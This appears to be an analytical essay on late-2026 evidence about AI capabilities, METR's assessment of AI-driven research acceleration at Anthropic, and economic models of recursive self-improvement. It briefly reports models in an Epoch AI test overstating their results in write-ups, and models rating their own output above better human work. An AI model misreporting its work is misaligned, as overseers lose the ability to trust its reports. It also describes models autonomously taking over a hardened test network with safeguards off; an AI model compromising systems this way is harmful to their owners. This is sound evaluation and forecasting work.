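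Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question dates from the late 1970s and concerns two ways of getting a single number from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger grids, a shortcut gives the determinant without writing out every term, and the number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the grid's width. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute it. Such results are rare because proving that something can't be done quickly means ruling out every possible method, including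 ones nobody has thought of.

These proofs show that AI can find ideas that the best mathematicians had failed to find, which removes one objection to superintelligence. But they are the best results from an unknown number of attempts, so they don't show how often AI can do this.

A cybersecurity result is closer to a repeated measurement, because several models faced the same test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs simulated company networks that an AI tries to take over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that by December two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network without help in every completed run. That network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and the models had to do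 original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

The conditions favored the models, since nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this task, while GPT-6 Astra, which scores only four points higher on Epoch's index, always did.

### Where the same models fall short

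The best models do much worse at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's staff and graded the results by hand. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the index.

The models' weaknesses were in judgement more than knowledge. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and struggled to pick out the findings that mattered. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is a serious flaw in a system that has to improve by checking its own work. In one partial success, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Epoch AI is one small organisation with unusual work, so the percentages won't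 carry over to other offices, but its tasks have the advantage of not being designed for easy marking.

Even the best AI models don't answer simple questions correctly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They built these from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

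Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. A model that errs at random on 3% of steps gets through five steps without an error 86% of the time, but through a hundred steps only 5% of the time. An AI that completes long tasks must therefore be catching and fixing many of its own mistakes. Mistakes are easier to catch in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker rejects a false step and a faulty program may crash, than in a report, where nothing automatically flags a misread chart.

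### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Most of the strong results so far are in work that a computer can check, probably in large part because of how models are trained. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to get when a program can run the code or check the proof. That signal is much harder to get for the choice of a research direction, where the answer may take years and people may still disagree about it. Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that other abilities may not have kept pace.

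METR tried to measure some of the rest in its November update. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

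Even in programming, work that passes an automatic check may not be good enough to use. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests. Maintainers care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which the tests don't cover.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about how AI performs in their own internal work. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's is about 9 minutes, or 177 times shorter. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation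 implied.

Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap. METR had no tasks that could confirm the 26.7-hour estimate, and the ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam uses the same models on both sides. Staff may also ask an AI for things that no one could do, which would lower its success rate. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is well ahead of the other two. But even if the ratios are several times too high, the gap would still be tenfold or more, and METR expects horizons to vary by orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

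How long such a gap would delay AI on open-ended work depends on whether its ability there grows as fast as its ability on checkable work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. If that holds for open-ended work, even a 133-fold gap means a delay of only about seven doublings, which is less than two years at the pace since 2024 and just under four at the pace since 2019. But if open-ended ability grows more slowly, as Naam's OpenAI figures suggest, the gap widens and the extrapolations above are a poor guide to when AI could do such work. Five months of data from one company aren't enough to show which is happening, and METR's open-ended tasks are too new to have a trend.

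AI research combines work that a computer can check with work that requires research taste. AI should get good at the checkable part first, such as testing whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate. The work that requires taste includes choosing which method to try and designing a useful test of AI ability. By METR's scoring, no model had yet designed such a test.

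## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic, though most of the evidence for how much is secret. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an investigation inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. If that is right, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. Yet when Epoch AI and others gave AI systems whole research problems to solve alone, the systems did badly.

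### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

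Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about the number, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal, so this is again mostly work that a computer can check.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

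The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable ways of analysing the scores, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the later rise was only the scores catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison misleading.

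The result also depends on models that the public has never used. With released models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But the data also fit a jump combined with a faster pace. When dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the scores quite well. If the jump came from training a larger kind of model, it would count towards the 1.9 even if research had not become faster.

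### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping competitors move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The redactions make the claim about the cause harder to check than the claim about the pace. Readers can redraw the trend from the index scores, as dprkay did, but they can't see why METR thinks AI is behind it. They also can't see how METR checked for bottlenecks, though it reports finding none likely to prevent further acceleration in the next year. Even the full version might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and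 that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

That leaves the judgement of METR's reviewers, who saw more than anyone else outside the company. One reason to take it seriously is that METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but it found the evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence to go on. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the February report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders couldn't see.

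The next report, in August, said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further improvement. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

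Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which a company crosses when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Crossing it has consequences under the policy, but no measurement here is good enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks it already has.

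### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure when they moved their forecasts earlier. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI at the start, in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

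One of those other factors could be reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist breaks Epoch's public index down by company in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance with OpenAI's speed-up, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. This would also help explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 for the whole industry, since OpenAI's faster pace is already part of the earlier trend.

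This seems a good account of how Anthropic's acceleration began, and it fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause then. We can't tell from public scores what is keeping the pace up now. The next year or so should help distinguish the two explanations, because gains from expanding reinforcement learning can't grow faster than a company's budget for long, whereas gains from AI's help with research should grow as the models get better.

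### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up its researchers by much more. The argument has three steps, and each requires a different assumption.

The first step is to work out how much faster algorithms must be improving if overall progress has doubled in pace. Suppose effective compute used to double four times a year, twice from more training compute and twice from better algorithms. At double the pace, it would double eight times a year. If training compute still accounts for two of those doublings, algorithms must account for six, three times as many as before. If algorithms had accounted for two-thirds of the old progress instead of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up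 and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

This step assumes that training compute kept growing at its old pace. If compute contributed three doublings instead of two, only five would need to come from algorithms. The step also assumes that the relationship between the index and effective compute stayed the same. If Anthropic had begun training its models more heavily on tasks like those in the index, scores could have risen faster with less algorithmic improvement.

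The second step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers find better algorithms by having ideas and testing them, and the tests need computing power. Cotra uses a simple model in which both matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute continues on its previous trend, the labour needed grows with the square of the speed-up, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

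Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiment compute. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more computing power. Tadepalli uses a similar model by Ryan Greenblatt, with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on experiment compute. In that model, increasing both inputs 2.5-fold makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Increasing only labour 2.5-fold gives a speed-up of about 1.7, less than half of the gain, and labour would have to increase more than fivefold to match the full speed-up. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, not 80%. Arguably, AI still deserves the credit if the company bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, but that kind of speed-up is expensive and can't continue unless the company keeps finding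 more chips.

The weights matter a good deal too. The table shows how much labour must speed up if experiment compute doesn't change course:

| Weight on labour | For algorithms to improve twice as fast | For algorithms to improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 8 times | 27 times |
| One-half (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 (Tadepalli) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Two-thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

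In all these models, extra labour can make up for scarce compute to some degree. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for results, no increase in labour could have produced the acceleration, so something else must have caused it.

The third step updates the estimate from the start of the acceleration to today. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so maintaining the same pace takes more and more labour. Suppose AI first made labour six times as fast, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the next one take 20% more labour. After nine months at six doublings a year instead of two, researchers have made three extra doublings. To keep up that pace, they now need 1.2³, or about 1.7, times the original sixfold increase in labour, which is about a tenfold increase in total. Cotra's own estimate for today is also about ten, though she calls it very uncertain.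 If AI's contribution began only recently, as METR's view of late 2025 suggests, researchers have used up fewer easy discoveries and the answer stays closer to the four-to-nine range.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many researchers would not have the same effect, because they would get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as one that a company would be just as happy to exchange for having its technical staff work four times as fast without any AI assistance, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considered a speed-up of that size very unlikely.

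If half of the old progress came from algorithms and the second step uses equal weights, Cotra's arithmetic implies that making researchers twice as fast speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.2. Making them four times as fast gives a factor of 1.5, and ten times as fast gives 2.1. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which by the same arithmetic would require researchers to be about 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast. So anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up of researchers hard to believe should also doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress, unless they reject one of Cotra's assumptions.

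### How much of the work AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic's own figures show that AI does much of the work, but it is hard to tell from them how much faster the research is going. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). The filing also shows that the code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

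Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had earlier put the second-quarter figure at eight times the 2021 to 2024 level, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity because it measured quantity rather than quality. The warning applies even more to the later figure, since it's hard to believe that engineers became five times more useful from one quarter to the next.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR nevertheless argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the eightfold increase means coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Every standard economic model he tried gives this result. A simple model raises code and everything else a researcher does to the power of their respective weights, then multiplies them. If code has a weight of one-third and nothing else changes, eight times as much code doubles output. With a weight of one-half,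 output rises 2.8 times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality looks especially weak, since people are much more willing to produce long, throwaway programs when an AI writes them.

The share of research that AI leads should be more informative than the number of lines of code it writes. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. One reason for caution is that Claude models did the rating, and Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better human work.

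Even if the 26% is accurate, it isn't enough to support Cotra's conclusion. If Claude's share took people no time at all and they did the other 74% at their old speed, the company would do only 1.35 times as much work. For a tenfold speed-up, people would have to do their 74% more than seven times as fast as before. Claude helps with that part too, so this isn't impossible, but the 26% measures only the work Claude leads and doesn't show it.

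### Why self-reported speed-ups run high

Anthropic's staff say informally that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra notes is close to her own estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are not good at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but it is less clear that people have become better at judging their own speed.

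Answers also depend on the question. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that people typically said AI tools had made them three times as fast, but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the first number to be higher. Someone who makes three charts in the time one used to take is working three times as fast, but if only one chart was needed, the value of their work hasn't tripled. METR saw tentative reasons to think that even the value estimates were too high. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. In Cotra's model, a twofold gain in labour would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times.

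METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by timing people instead of asking them. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

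That is a large difference between two models, and it comes on top of whatever help Opus 4.6 already gave. But everyone in the study used AI, so the study doesn't measure the total speed-up. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a script's running time is easy to measure.

### When AI does the research alone

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent methods themselves.

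*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found a similar gap between agents' engineering and their judgment. Agents given two unpublished research questions did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These tests are a small sample, covering one training method and two research questions, and they all leave people out. At Anthropic, people choose the problems and discard the bad answers. Fable 5 was nearly useless as an inventor in Epoch's test, yet in METR's pilot people using it were 1.8 times as fast as people using its predecessor. An AI can evidently speed up research a lot without being able to do it alone.

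Epoch's results are harder to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. If choosing ideas and judging results took a fifth of a researcher's time before AI, and AI can't help with either, researchers could become at most five times as fast, even if everything else took no time. A tenfold speed-up would be possible only if those two tasks took a tenth of their time or less. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at these tasks than the ones Epoch tested, but METR couldn't test this because it worked from records and interviews.

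## Would automated research lead to runaway progress?

If AI could do all of AI research, including choosing what to study and judging the results, which it still does badly, progress would speed up immediately because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. It's less clear that progress would then keep accelerating. Better AI does more research, but each discovery makes the next one harder, and an intelligence explosion happens only if the first effect continues to outweigh the second. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, have warned that automated research could cause such an explosion. Several economists and technology writers think the feedback is too weak to cause one.

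### The condition for an explosion

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company gets from a given stock of chips. If *A* is efficiency and *S* is all the research done so far, then

A ∝ S^r

Now suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so new research arrives at a rate proportional to *A*, and *S* grows at a rate proportional to *A*/*S*. Since *S* is proportional to A^(1/r), this gives

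growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If *r* is 1, growth is steady. If it is below 1, growth slows, even though AI does all the work and there are more AI researchers every month.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take about 20 months in total. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the tenth takes 256 years.

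| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to 32 times the efficiency | Time to 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 15.5 years | 512 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 2.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

The middle rows show that the threshold matters less in the short run than the word "explosion" implies. Efficiency rises 32-fold in 35 months with *r* at 0.9, and in 27 months with *r* at 1.1. People at the time would have trouble telling whether *r* was above or below the threshold.

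The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. In practice, researchers duplicate some of one another's work, and copies of a single model may duplicate even more. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that repetition and waste will grow as companies put more agents on a problem, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. If doubling the researchers raises the pace by a factor of only 1.4, but *r* is still 2 over the long run, the threshold for *r* stays at 1 but the explosion is slower. Each doubling then takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the whole series of doublings takes about 38 months.

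Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected companies to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers soon after automating AI research. He thought they could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, roughly a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, into a year or less. By the definition of *r*, a gain that large requires total research to grow 100,000-fold if *r* is 1, or about 316-fold if *r* is 2. His forecast therefore relied more on an enormous initial jump in labour than on later feedback.

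### Why the doublings have to stop

Nobody in this debate expects efficiency to become infinite. With *r* = 2, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours, barely enough time to train a large model, let alone test and deploy it.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that the infinity comes from treating improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps. Researchers have an idea, test it, train a new model and use that model to work on the next idea. The paper calls the length of one cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount of capability. Capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

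A minimum generation time still allows extremely fast growth. If a new generation appears every six months and each one squares the last one's score, a score of 2 becomes 65,536 in two years. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but the score never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Efficiency may also have a ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, so research can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go. As AI approaches such a ceiling, *r* falls towards zero. In practice, the distance to the ceiling matters much more than the infinite series. If the ceiling is ten doublings away, *r* = 2 gives a thousandfold gain in 20 months before progress stops, but if it is two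 doublings away, progress stops after a fourfold gain.

In this model, greater efficiency means more AI researchers of the same quality, so the model describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the model as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### Are ideas getting harder to find too quickly?

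When efficiency and research inputs both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, triples every year. The number of staff at the leading companies and the stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1, which is the threshold.

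The estimate is very uncertain. Other studies that Cunningham and colleagues collect put efficiency growth at 1.5 times a year for small models, 2.5 times for pre-training at the largest scale, 3.5 times for all stages of training together, and 10 times in the highest case. If research inputs triple every year, these figures give values for *r* of 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1. So we can't tell from the published evidence which of the two worked cases is closer to the truth, although a thousandfold gain takes under two years in one and five centuries in the other.

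David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" that good ideas become harder to find in almost every field. The standard example is the computer chip. By the 2010s, it took about 18 times as many researchers to double the density of transistors as it had in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence that chip ideas got harder to find, but *r* was still well above 1. Density doubled about twenty times over those decades while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes *r* roughly five. If the chips had been able to do that research themselves, with nothing else in short supply, progress would have exploded.

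Thorstad also points out that huge growth in computing power has produced only steady, linear gains in tasks such as chess. Whether the gains are linear depends on how one measures performance. Players' ratings are on a logarithmic scale, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. We can't infer much from either measure about how useful a program is at research.

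In a November 2026 essay, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas apply the argument that ideas get harder to find to AI itself. They accept that AI progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. They use an economic model to conclude that AI ideas are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Smith (2026) summarises their essay in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

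We would expect each advance to take more resources in either case, though. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, each extra point takes about 15% more effective compute than the last because of how the scale relates to compute. Ideas getting harder to find does count against an explosion, but they get harder at every value of *r* in the table above, including 2. Garicano and Imas's case therefore depends on ideas getting harder quickly enough to offset the extra researchers.

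### What happens when experiments are scarce

The simple model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

Economists model this with a second input. If *L* is labour, *E* is the computing power available for experiments, and both count equally, the amount of research is

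R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is high, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for instance because researchers pick better ones. When σ is near zero, extra labour is of little use without extra compute, just as extra drivers are of little use without extra lorries. The table shows how much research gets done if labour grows and experiment compute doesn't.

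| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.3 times the research | 30 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 (impossible to replace) | no gain | no gain | no gain |

The second row is the assumption behind Cotra's estimate that Anthropic's researchers have become about ten times as fast. An explosion is then still possible, but only if *r* is above 2 instead of above 1, because doubling labour no longer doubles the research.

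In the third row, an explosion is impossible whatever *r* is. A million AI researchers could at most double the pace of research, since they would spend nearly all their time waiting for results. Once research reaches that pace, progress slows because new ideas get harder to find. With *r* = 2, each doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 1.41, so at a constant pace each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last. Automation would speed up progress once, and after that progress would depend on new chips as much as it does now.

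In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure which row is right. They assembled data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of a model like this one. One version implies that labour can replace computing power, and the other implies that it can't.

Whether automated research would lead to runaway progress depends heavily on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can test ideas on small models, better algorithms let each test use less computing power, so a fixed stock of chips can run more tests every year. But if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers must test near the size of the best current models, which keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has come mostly from methods whose benefits appear at large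 scale. In the extreme case they consider, once algorithms get ahead of the computing power needed to use them, improving them further doesn't help at all. More hopefully, they also suggest that researchers may have developed methods for large scale only because companies kept buying more chips. A company that couldn't get more chips might look for other methods and find them.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has built several of the models on the other side of the debate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest, in which the supply of computing power can grow. AI raises output across the economy, and some of that output pays for more chips and more research in other fields, including chip design. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in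 other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

This seems the right reply to anyone who assumes the stock of chips will never grow. But it also suggests the sceptics are partly right, because the loop now depends on factories, power stations and investors, all of which are slower than software. Six years is much longer than the simple model's 20 months, and companies' ability to keep paying for chips depends on how useful AI is outside research. The condition about tasks also matters, because if a few research tasks can't be automated for a decade, people will have to do them at human speed.

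### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues that AI will soon be able to do those tasks. According to Smith, Patel's November 2026 essay begins with how suddenly AI became good at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel says AI has improved just as suddenly wherever a computer could check answers and a model could practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research is another such field, since it rewards persistence and knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and experiments show whether an idea worked. Models already work at about ten times human speed, so automated researchers as good as the best people would make algorithmic progress much faster.

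In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. But he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The analogy fits some parts of AI research well and others poorly. A computer can check a proof with far less effort than it takes to find one. But checking whether a new training method works on a large model can mean training one, which takes weeks and a great deal of money. Cunningham and Shetty draw this distinction in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), which compares AI agents to pickers working their way up a tree. Agents can cheaply try thousands of prompts, or versions of the software around a model, and keep whatever scores best. Pre-training is harder for them because feedback takes so long, so more of the possible improvements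 are out of reach without careful thought.

If agents improve only the easy parts of building a model, their gains run out. Suppose two stages use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of a thousand. The total falls by only about half, because the other stage hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Progress accelerates for a while, perhaps dramatically, and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining stage. They also think AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the messier work that most of the economy needs.

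Some evidence suggests that models' judgement is improving as well. When Anthropic compared models with its own researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project, Claude models from 2025 did better than the researcher half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This favours Patel's view, but picking the better of two next steps is easier than inventing a method, and Epoch AI found that models working alone fell far short of a recent human invention.

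Even if Patel is right about mathematics, the argument shows only that AI can do the research, not that *r* is above 1 or that there will be enough chips to run the experiments. AI for mathematics could go from useless to superhuman without relying on each new discovery to drive the next.

### The number in dispute

In the simple model, a 1% gain in efficiency raises total research effort by 1%. If the true figure is *p*%, progress sustains its own acceleration only if the strength of the loop, *r* × *p*, is above 1. Scarce experiments lower *p*, and so does any part of the research that AI can't do.

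Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of today's loop from Epoch's index, on which each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort to meet the condition, which is about 15% more research per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

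Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual productivity gain per index point. Anthropic's engineers said Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out in early 2025, there was no clear evidence of any gain, and the index has risen 16 points since. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

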